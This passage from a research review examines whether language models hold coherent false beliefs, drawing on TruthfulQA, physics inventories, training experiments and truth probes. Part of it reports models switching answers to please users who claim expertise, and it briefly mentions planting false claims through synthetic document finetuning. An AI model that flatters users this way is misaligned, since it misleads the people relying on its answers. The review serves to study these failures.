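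The models may have learned these mistakes from text that people wrote, or the same options may look plausible to everyone. Neither explanation requires a theory. A model could pick the most popular mistake on every question without any of its mistakes supporting another.

More recent models make fewer errors on physics tests, and the errors they still make often have little to do with physics. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o screenshots of questions from 54 inventories. It averaged 71% in English. Across all languages, it got 81% of text-only questions right but 49% of those that depended on a picture.

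GPT-4o answered every question three times. When it was wrong all three times, it gave the same wrong answer in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% for random choice among four wrong options. Its errors also tended to persist across languages. If it got a question wrong three times in English, it was right only 18% of the time in other languages, compared with 82% if it had been right three times in English. Many of its errors were therefore stable, though that could be because it misread the same picture each time.

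Most of these inventories have been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions in training. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* by using 21 questions on relative motion that were not yet online. They gave each question 30 times to three leading models of December 2025. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2 73% without its reasoning mode and 85 to 86% with it. A group of 267 first-year physics students got 62%.

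Tufino and colleagues coded the models' descriptions of each picture separately from their physics reasoning and found that most errors began with a misread picture. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 30 times on a question about adding velocities that 84% of students got right. The error was consistent, but it came from misinterpreting the drawing, not from a false theory of motion.

GPT-5.2 got another question wrong 97% of the time when the English translation described a frame of reference as "comoving", a word that physicists associate with Einstein's relativity. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model got the question right 80% of the time. That looks like fragmented knowledge, in which one technical word triggers an answer from a different part of physics.

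Tufino and colleagues also report that the models' errors concentrate on one wrong option, while the students' are more spread out. But they compared 30 attempts by one model with one attempt each by 267 students. Each student might also have given the same answer 30 times, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more consistent than students.

Tests like these are becoming less useful for studying misconceptions in the strongest models. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 questions correctly every time, which leaves few errors to compare.

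### A claim and its opposite

The simplest test of logical fit is to ask about a claim and its opposite. If a token must be either red or blue, a model that gives red a 70% chance should give blue 30%. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran this test on three small models playing people in a discussion. Each request included the model's own previous probability and its neighbours'. For the opposite claim, Imel and Qi converted these probabilities to match, so that the information stayed the same.

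The probabilities that models gave to a claim and its opposite often did not sum to 1. On 2,304 requests from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's two probabilities summed to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims that fact-checkers had examined, they summed to about 1.19, and the excess was much larger for true claims (0.35) than for false ones (0.02). All three models had the same problem in a controlled set of 24 situations with exactly two outcomes. Switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as an ordinary paraphrase did, so a model can be consistent when a claim is reworded and still be inconsistent when asked about its opposite.

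A total above one suggests that a model tends to favour whichever claim it is shown. But the total fell below one when Imel and Qi restored the original evidence to the simulation requests, so this tendency wasn't constant. Averaging many answers didn't remove the discrepancy either.

These results show why researchers should ask about both a claim and its exact opposite before concluding that a model believes something false. If a model gives a myth a 70% chance of being true and its opposite 60%, those answers are better evidence of how it answers questions than of what it believes about the myth. The results don't show that the models' false ideas are incoherent, because a claim and its exact opposite can't both be false. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model holds a belief either, since a model that always answered 50% would pass perfectly. The three models were also very small,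 and Smolin and Wilder found far fewer such conflicts in the most capable models.

A tendency to answer "no" can be just as misleading. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) showed models 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a subtly falsified version of each. They expected the models to recognise the real definitions and miss many of the fakes, but GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96% of the fakes and 84% of the real definitions, so it must have rejected both versions of at least 80% of the definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency, accepting 75% of the real definitions and 37% of the fakes.

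Rejecting both versions isn't a contradiction, because two definitions can both be inadequate. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because the prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a place for the definition but not for the term it defines. They also read samples of the models' explanations and found that most models usually invented a fault when they rejected a real definition, whereas GPT-5.2 with reasoning often had a sensible objection but set too strict a standard.

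One of the wrong acceptances involved "standby redundancy," which means keeping spare parts inactive until a primary part fails. The falsified definition left out the primary part, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it. But the model put the primary part back in when it explained its answer, so it had the right idea despite giving the wrong verdict.

### Clusters of linked questions

Asking a model several linked questions is a better way to see whether its answers fit together than asking about one claim and its opposite. In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) built 119 clusters of yes-or-no questions about medical specialists. One cluster contains questions about whether a surgeon is a medical specialist, a type of medical specialist, and so on. Others test whether models apply a fact about a category to its subcategories, for example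 that orthopaedic paediatric surgeons are medical specialists because they are surgeons and surgeons are medical specialists.

If a model had firmly learned that surgeons aren't medical specialists, it should have got every question in that cluster wrong. But the models, which included Llama 2 and Mixtral, got at least one question right in more than 98% of the clusters. The researchers also wrote ten scenarios in which a hospital rule applied to some specialists but not others. Depending on the model, four to ten of the scenarios produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and none produced only wrong ones.

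These contradictions were between right and wrong answers, so they don't rule out misconceptions by themselves. Clusters with only wrong answers were nearly absent, which is better evidence against misconceptions, because a false idea about surgeons should have produced some. But medical job titles are familiar and easy to look up, so they are a poor place to look for misconceptions. The same method would be more informative for subjects in which many people share a false theory.

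In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) measured how well a model's knowledge of related facts predicts whether it will answer a question correctly. For a question about mountain peaks and the tree line, for example, one related fact is that trees grow on mountains. They took these facts from a database and paired each with a false statement, because some models answered "yes" to almost everything. This consistency was low but rose with model size, up to the largest model they tested, which had 66 billion weights.

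Researchers could adapt this method to false beliefs by predicting which wrong answer a model will give, not just whether it will be wrong. If they could predict its mistake about peaks from its mistakes about trees, that would be good evidence that the mistakes fit together.

Models can also apply one rule when they speak and another when they interpret. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" that could be true but that nobody can sensibly assert. Most of the models recognised that the sentence is odd, and they accepted it much more readily when an imaginary speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

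Zheng and colleagues then asked models what Robin might say in a given situation and, separately, which situation Robin might be in after making a given statement. In one situation, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most models predicted that Robin would just call it unsafe, on the assumption that people assert what they believe. But given the statement "It's safe, but I don't believe that it is", many of the same models answered that Robin could well be in that situation. Letting the models reason before answering made such mismatches more common.

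The models' written reasoning suggests that they often recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin would say. The experiment shows that a model can judge a sentence correctly without using that judgment in other tasks that involve the same idea. It tested how models understand somebody else's assertions, so it doesn't show whether their own assertions match their beliefs.

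### When true facts don't connect either

Models sometimes fail to draw even simple conclusions from facts they have learned. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They trained models on made-up statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could complete the statement but couldn't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

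The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they could do the logic. But they couldn't retrieve a fact learned in training from the other direction, much as Jack could give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number but couldn't say who lived in 23-H. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training generalises better if researchers have a model draw inferences from the training text and add them to the training data.

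Models also struggle to combine two facts they learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of made-up facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models couldn't say where the person's spouse was born unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could sometimes answer without writing it out when one of the two facts was a real one they had learned in pretraining.

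These failures make implication tests harder to interpret. If a model gives a false answer and then denies something that follows from it, the false answer may be isolated, or the model may just be bad at connecting what it has stored. Facts that researchers edit into a model often fail to change its related answers too. This is another reason to compare a model's false ideas with true ones, preferably ones it learned in a similar way. A fair test should also let the model reason in writing, since some connections appear only then.

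### Looking for a single law

The most direct way to look for a theory is to work out the rule behind a model's wrong answers. Keyon Vafa and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. If it had done so by discovering Newton's law of gravity, teaching it to predict the force on each planet should have been easy.

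They trained it a little further to predict forces, and it did badly. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's. When they repeated this with different samples of solar systems, they got different formulas.

This is evidence that the model's wrong answers conflict with each other. A model with one false law of gravity would have made the same kind of error in every sample, so the search should have found roughly the same false formula each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned task-specific shortcuts instead of a general law. The result also answers part of the argument from compression, because the model predicted very accurately without finding the compact law that would have covered every orbit.

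The model learned only from coordinates, though. A language model reads many explanations of Newton's law and many mistaken ideas about force, so it could learn a theory from the text without discovering one in the data. The force predictions also came after extra training, which may have added some of the inconsistency. To apply the same test to a language model, researchers would have to ask it for numerical predictions across many situations, fit a rule to its errors in half of them, and see whether that rule predicts its errors in the other half.

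## Training experiments on where stable errors come from

Errors in a finished model are hard to trace to their source because the training text is enormous and contains many versions of most claims. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on text they have chosen and checking which errors it learns.

### Imitated human falsehoods

Much of this work builds on a distinction that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) drew in *TruthfulQA* between two reasons a model may answer falsely. The first is that it has not learned its training text well enough. For example, when they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812, about a tenth of the right number. The second is that it has learned to repeat false claims that are common in that text. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text accurately will tend to write it too. Lin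 and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text.

TruthfulQA tested whether language models learn myths by imitating their training text. If they do, larger models should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more myths. The test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same type. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

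Confusing wording in these questions might have caused the errors, especially as Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. To check, they changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Confusing wording therefore probably doesn't explain most of the errors. But similar scores don't guarantee that a model repeated the same myth when a question was paraphrased.

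The term "imitative falsehood" describes where an error comes from but doesn't specify its form. The claim about knuckles could be an isolated false fact, while a model that imitates people's explanations of motion might learn a whole theory of impetus. Imitation could also explain some errors that different models share, since they learn from much of the same text.

Models have since improved a great deal on *TruthfulQA*, but it's hard to tell what that means. TurnTrout (2025) found in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could score up to 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a new version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. Their announcement, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "likely close to a human baseline", although the human score comes from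 the version with written answers.

The new version has a similar flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words. A simple classifier using only these features picked out right answers with 69% accuracy. The word "nothing", for instance, appears in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a study in which a small language model learned to choose the right answer 83% of the time without seeing the question.

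Current models reportedly approach the human score. They may have stopped repeating myths, or they may have learned that the dull, negative answer is usually right. The questions have been public since 2021, so the training data may also have included them.

### Random errors against one false rule

*TruthfulQA* can't show how training text produces an error, because nobody controlled the training text of the models it tests. Krestnikov (2026) controlled the text in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small networks from scratch on mathematical problems. Each training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once incorrectly.

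In one set, the wrong solutions contained random errors. The right solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 15, and the wrong one to 2*x* + 11. In the other set, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Nothing in the text indicated which solutions were right.

Researchers usually test which solution a network prefers by comparing the probabilities it gives to the right solution and to one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison is biased when an error can take several forms. Suppose there are ten possible errors, and a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It will give the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right solution will have the higher probability in every comparison, even though the network doesn't favour right solutions overall.

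To remove the bias, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that could have appeared:

*share* = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)]

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50% no matter how many forms the error can take, so a higher share is evidence of a bias towards the right solution.

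| Network size (weights) | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the text | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

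The largest network favoured right solutions over random errors by only 9 points. The effect looked four times as large when measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons that the right solution wins. At that network size, a separate set of problems gave almost the same result (59.4%).

Small networks give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in their training text. This lowers their shares because the calculation adds up all the possible errors, so the low shares don't mean that the smaller networks preferred errors. In a related experiment with no errors in the training text, the smallest network's share was only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

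The right solution had no advantage at any network size when the wrong solutions all followed one false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest network's share was 49.3%.

The difference also appeared when the networks wrote their own solutions. The largest networks solved 53% of new problems correctly when trained with random errors and 36% when trained with a false rule. This is partly because random errors split the probability among different wrong solutions, while a single false rule does not. The correct solution can therefore be the most likely one after training with random errors, even if the wrong solutions together are more likely.

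The proportion of right to wrong solutions in the training text also affected the results. With four different random errors for every right solution, the largest network still gave the right one a 36% share, above the 20% expected from frequency alone. But when 80% of the solutions followed one false rule, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version the replacements were consistent, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Networks trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original only 46 to 49% of the time, so they didn't filter out the consistent falsehoods here either. With random replacements, they preferred the original about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that they favored the truth, because there are so many possible replacements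 that a network with no preference for the truth would still choose the original in nearly every comparison.

### A failed explanation

Krestnikov's first explanation was compression, which Yildirim and Paul also thought might lead a model to learn theories. A network can store one false rule in about as little space as the true one, but it has to store random errors one by one. If this is why networks filter out random errors, they should filter out a complicated false rule more strongly than a simple one.

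Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov measured the right solutions' share of the probability. In the first, several false rules alternated at random. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest networks' pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the right solutions' share stayed at 48%. Accuracy rose because the two rules split the wrong solutions' probability.

The second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and a larger table made the rule longer. The largest network's share for right solutions rose from 56% to 72% as the table grew, when compared with only the wrong solution in the text. It didn't rise when compared with every wrong solution the table could have produced (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%). The network had probably not learned the longer tables, so it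 spread its probability over many wrong numbers. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that networks favour right answers more strongly when the false rule is longer, and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they demonstrate.

The experiment also produced an exception to the main result. When the table had only one entry, the rule added the same number every time, so it was as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet correct solutions had a share of 56% in the largest network and 63% in the smallest, and differences in length can't explain this. This may be partly because the rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So some consistent false rules do lose ground to the truth, but it isn't known which ones do.

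A further experiment suggests that predictability is the important factor. Krestnikov trained larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and tested them on problems they hadn't seen. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied only how one of them was chosen for the training text.

| How the text selected the wrong answer | Share for the right answer |
|---|---|
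| At random | 54 to 57% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43 to 45% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers | 48 to 49% |
| By the sum of all the numbers, which the networks never learned to use | 53 to 56% |

The right answer had an advantage only when the networks couldn't predict which wrong answer would appear. When one digit determined the wrong answer, the right answer's share of the probability fell below half. This doesn't prove that the networks gave the false rule's answer more probability than the right one, because they may just have been less certain of the arithmetic. In the networks with 474 million weights, the right answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with that wrong answer alone.

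### Why the result may not carry over to large models

These small networks mostly retained consistent falsehoods through training, and had learned them as rules. With a single false rule, right and wrong solutions to unseen problems were about equally likely, so the networks must have been applying the false rule to new cases instead of recalling examples, which is part of what a coherent misconception requires.

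But a network that gives each rule half the probability hasn't settled on the false one. Its sampled answers would be right about half the time, so it might seem to be guessing. Its wrong answers would still agree with one another, because they would all come from a stored rule, even though chance would decide when that rule appeared.

The training text was also unusually favorable to the false rule. Half of all solutions followed it, whereas real pupils make many different algebra mistakes. The text also contained little besides these solutions, so nothing in it contradicted the rule. In real text, a false rule appears alongside everything people write about prices, measurements and physics, which can contradict it. When Krestnikov made some false solutions conflict with checks from other kinds of mathematics, the largest network preferred the right solution in about 60% of comparisons instead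 of 51%. This suggests that links to other knowledge can weaken a false rule, but Krestnikov measured only pairwise accuracy here and doesn't interpret the result.

Krestnikov makes no claims about large chatbots, which also go through post-training that often rewards true answers. Researchers can plant a false claim in a large model through synthetic document finetuning, which trains it on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. But this wouldn't show which false claims the model has come to hold from ordinary text.

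Krestnikov also didn't test whether the networks' other answers followed from the false rule. A pupil who thinks that 3(*x* + 2) equals 3*x* + 2 should also think that three bags, each with an apple and two pears, contain three apples and two pears. We can't tell from the experiments with small networks whether a language model would make that connection.

### Teaching a model ten mistakes at once

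In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught students' mistakes to three existing models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. They wanted to build tools for education, such as a simulated student for trainee teachers to practise on. They wrote a program that produces equations with right and wrong worked solutions, based on mistakes that earlier researchers had documented in schools. One mistake is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, the same false rule that Krestnikov used.

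The researchers first trained the models to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly. When they then taught a model a single mistake, it got steadily better at reproducing the mistake and steadily worse at solving equations correctly, even types of equation where the mistake doesn't apply. Adding one correct example for every four wrong ones largely prevented this.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models applied the mistake too widely. That is plausible, but for those other equations they report only how often the models were right. A false rule about brackets cannot apply to an equation without brackets, so some of the decline may have come from the models getting worse at algebra in general.

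Training on ten mistakes at once had the opposite effect. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the mistakes, while their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helped the models tell right from wrong. A simpler explanation may be that a model trained on a single mistake can ignore what the prompt asks for and make that mistake every time. When several mistakes apply to the same equation, the model has to use the request to predict the solution.

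These models learned both the false rules and the true ones, but they didn't necessarily believe the false ones. A model that multiplies only the first term when asked for a particular student's mistake, and otherwise solves the equation correctly, isn't disposed to treat the false rule as true. It is more like an experienced teacher who can predict a pupil's mistakes. The model that learned a single mistake comes closer to having a false belief, because the mistake interfered with its attempts to answer correctly.

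A mistake would be stronger evidence of belief if it appeared where nobody had asked for it, such as in a word problem about bags of fruit, but Liu and colleagues tested only the kinds of equation they had used in training. Their results do show that reliably reproducing a misconception, even on new equations, isn't enough evidence that a model holds it.

The experiment also suggests that people's explanations may do more than their wrong answers alone to teach a model a false rule. When the training examples gave the wrong final answers without the steps, the models reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples. For several mistakes, the figure was below 1%. But this was further training on up to 1,600 examples, which is vastly less text than pretraining uses.

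### Coherence at the level of a character

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt told the model whether to make a mistake. Ordinary text has subtler clues, such as who seems to be writing. Andreas's toy encyclopedia experiment showed that a network can learn several authors' beliefs and infer which author it is imitating. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models also group authors into broader personas. News organisations and health agencies, for example, may share a formal style and tend to be right about the same things. A model that recognises this kind of author could give true answers on a subject even if it has seen few such authors write about it.

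To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot model based on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to most of the *TruthfulQA* questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are largely unrelated. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for instance, gives a model no information about whether one cold day disproves global warming. Even so, human judges rated 58% of the model's answers to the new questions as truthful, up from 32% before training. When the researchers trained it on false answers instead, the figure fell to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't make it more truthful.

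A fairly small amount of training on particular myths made the model more likely to repeat other myths. It can't have learned those other myths from the new training, so it must have learned them earlier. Joshi and colleagues think the training moved the model towards an untruthful character.

The model may instead have just learned a style of answering. Many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption, so a model could do well by learning to deny what the question assumes, and badly by learning to accept it. On a second test, with 83 questions about misconceptions from another source, training on true answers raised the model's score only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance, but training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The shift towards truth may therefore have depended largely on the style of the *TruthfulQA* questions. The shift towards falsehood was more general, though the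 model could still have learned to accept whatever a question assumed.

In a second, more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on sums by imaginary speakers. Each symbol had two possible meanings. For example, one symbol might mean addition or subtraction, so combining 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. The researchers randomly picked one meaning of each symbol to count as true.

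In one version, two speakers nearly always used the true meanings of all four symbols, and a third nearly always used the false ones. The network was also given new speakers' uses of three of the symbols and had to predict how they would use the fourth. It predicted that speakers who had used the true meanings would continue to do so, as would those who had used the false ones. In the other version, each of the original speakers was right about a different pair of symbols. The network's predictions were then no longer consistent in this way, and it even predicted that the most truthful new speaker would get the fourth symbol wrong.

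This is good evidence that a network can learn which answers belong together and extend a speaker's pattern to a case it hasn't seen. But the network didn't detect truth as such. The "true" meanings were true only because the researchers had labelled them that way, so the network would have learned just as well from a group of speakers who shared the same errors. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a related way for a network to learn to separate true statements from false ones. In the paper's simplified training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so telling them apart helped the network predict what came next.

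Characters could therefore make a model's errors more orderly than they look when researchers pool answers from many prompts. A model might repeat many myths in prompts that bring out one character and none in prompts that bring out another. In the experiment with imaginary speakers, Joshi and colleagues could usually recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, which suggests that the network worked out both before choosing between them. So a false answer in one character doesn't mean that the model lacks the true one.

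But a character who repeats popular myths doesn't necessarily have a coherent misconception. The claims that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and that broken mirrors bring bad luck don't support each other, and go together only because the same sort of person might repeat both. To find a coherent misconception within a character, researchers would have to take a false claim and test whether the model can work out consequences of it that the imitated authors are unlikely to have written about.

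Characters also can't explain every error that depends on context. There is no obvious group of authors who think Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox, so Llama-3.1-8B's error probably has some other source.

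## What internal activations show about false answers

In the experiment with imaginary speakers, Joshi and colleagues could usually find both the true and the false answer in a small network's activations. If large language models work similarly, their activations may contain the right answer in some cases where they output a false one. Researchers use probes to look for these right answers.

### How a truth probe works

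To build a truth probe, researchers start with statements whose truth isn't in doubt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. Each of the model's 32 layers gives 4,096 numbers per sentence. For each layer, they subtracted the average across sentences and fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the sentences:

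*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

The *h* values are a sentence's activations after the subtraction, the *w* values are the probe's weights, and *p* is the probability that the sentence is true. Fitting adjusts these weights until true sentences get a high *p* and false ones a low *p*, without changing the language model. Researchers call the list of *w* values a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises *p*.

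Suppose a model had only two activations. "Paris is in France" gives (2, −1), "Paris is in Japan" gives (−2, 1), and the program fits weights of 1 and −0.5. The first sentence then has an *s* of 2.5 and a *p* of 0.92, and the second has an *s* of −2.5 and a *p* of 0.08. The probe should be tested on a sentence that the program didn't use for fitting. If "Oslo is in Norway" gives (1, 0.5), its *s* is 0.75 and its *p* is 0.68, so the probe classifies it correctly, but with a *p* closer to 0.5.

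Most studies grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

A probe that works on statements about cities may be detecting something specific to cities rather than truth, so researchers also test it on other subjects. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these five types of statement also worked well on the other four.

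### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They used four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten sets of questions. The probes worked best on activations from the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

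They then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The gains were large even on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. But the method can't help when all 30 answers are wrong, as we'd expect them to be if the model had a firm misconception.

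Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise different kinds of error. The probes were good at identifying questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers (AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying questions where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Scattered guesses therefore seem easy to detect from the activations, while consistent errors are harder to tell apart from other responses.

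In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The score could come from the model's output or from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output.

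One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It's a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it's right | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
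| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. But even the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". Ranking an answer first is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it might appear.

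On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Most of the errors weren't like this. The models' usual answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised this to 32% when the correct answer was always among the candidates. On balance, the probe therefore corrected only about one in seven of the wrong answers. The others could come from ignorance or false beliefs, or the probe may have missed what the model had stored.

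Ignorance may matter less in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model hasn't stored ("empty shelves") from facts that it has stored but can't recall ("lost keys"). In its tests, frontier models had stored nearly all the facts but still often failed to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial fraction of the facts they had otherwise missed.

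This kind of error is a failure of retrieval or expression rather than a misconception or plain ignorance. It resembles Lucille's trouble with the name Gretl, which she could recognise but not recall. The model's knowledge of the true answer is fragmentary, because the model can use it to judge candidate answers but not to produce the right one. The false answer may come from a fragment too. BMW does make an engine called the B58, so Gemma was probably using a true fact where it didn't apply, as a student might misapply a p-prim.

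These questions are unlikely to reveal a misconception, though, because a false belief about who released a record implies little else. Gekhman and colleagues also note that they didn't test related facts.

### Is the sense of truth itself fragmented?

Orgad and colleagues doubt that a probe picks up something like truth in general, which all of the above assumes. Probes tested on tasks they hadn't been trained on rarely did better than a simple measure of confidence taken from the model's output. The exceptions were mostly cases where the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. They conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth.

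Ying and colleagues found a similar failure with sycophancy. They asked a model science questions, then repeated them, adding that the user was an expert who preferred a different answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected when the model had switched its answer to please the user, with an AUC of about 0.55. Post-training may be part of the cause, because similar probes reached 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before post-training and 0.62 after.

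But a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked well on all of them. A general truth direction can therefore exist even if a probe trained on one subject doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations step by step and found some that worked for every kind of truth, some for several kinds, and some for only one.

Probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original.

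*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. The direction worked almost perfectly on the original *TruthfulQA* questions, but its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 (chance is 0.5) on paraphrases, even when only some of the words changed. Models without this unusual training may behave differently.

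A probe trained on one wording may fail on another because of a limitation in the probe, not the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered set of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.96 before the changes. The AUC generally fell as the text became less probable under the model. Translation also lowered it, though the translated text was no less probable.

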